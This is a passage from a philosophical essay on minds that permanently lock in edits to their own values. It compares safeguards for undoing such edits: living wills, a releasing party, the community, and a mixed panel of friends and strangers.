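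Advance instructions to restore the old values, such as Suber's living will, are a different kind of protection, and Amador and colleagues' point about verifiable needs applies to them. An outsider can check whether the condition is met in an instruction such as "restore me if the community stops its work with refugees for two years." But "restore me if this stops being good for me" depends entirely on the reader's judgement, and the devoted mind will disagree with it.

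Such instructions cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. Schelling worries about emergencies in which people need to see children they had arranged never to see again, or need to drive after giving up their licences. Instructions can also go out of date, as Dutch patients found with their psychiatric directives. Friends may hesitate to carry them out against a contented mind's wishes, and they may be right to, because the mind's values may have changed for good reasons that the instructions didn't mention.

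A releasing party can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. Schelling's inspector comes when he hears somebody screaming to get out, but that does not help a mind that never screams. A releasing party for entrenched edits would have to visit on fixed dates, compare the mind's current life with its earlier records, and talk to people outside the community. It would also need the power to act without a request, and that power would be dangerous if abused.

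The community itself is the worst candidate, for the same reason that a prelate was a doubtful judge of vows. It does have some duty to release its members. Bagchi discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Dori Kimel that people who receive a promise ought to release the person who made it if the promise turns out to be regrettable. But they usually learn of the regret from the person who feels it. If a community's members can't feel regret, the community would have to look for reasons to release them, and it would rarely want to find one.

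Old friends know the mind better than strangers do, but they may simply miss the person it used to be. A panel with a majority of friends and at least one stranger would reduce both risks. The panel would also need to last as long as the mind does, and few human institutions have lasted a thousand years without changing their purpose.

Giving a panel the power to release the mind from its commitment also weakens the benefits permanence was meant to provide. The employer who wants his obedient worker back can no longer gain anything by threatening the mind, but he can threaten the panel. The mind could keep the panel members' names secret, but its neighbours might then trust the arrangement less because they could not judge how easily the panel would give in.
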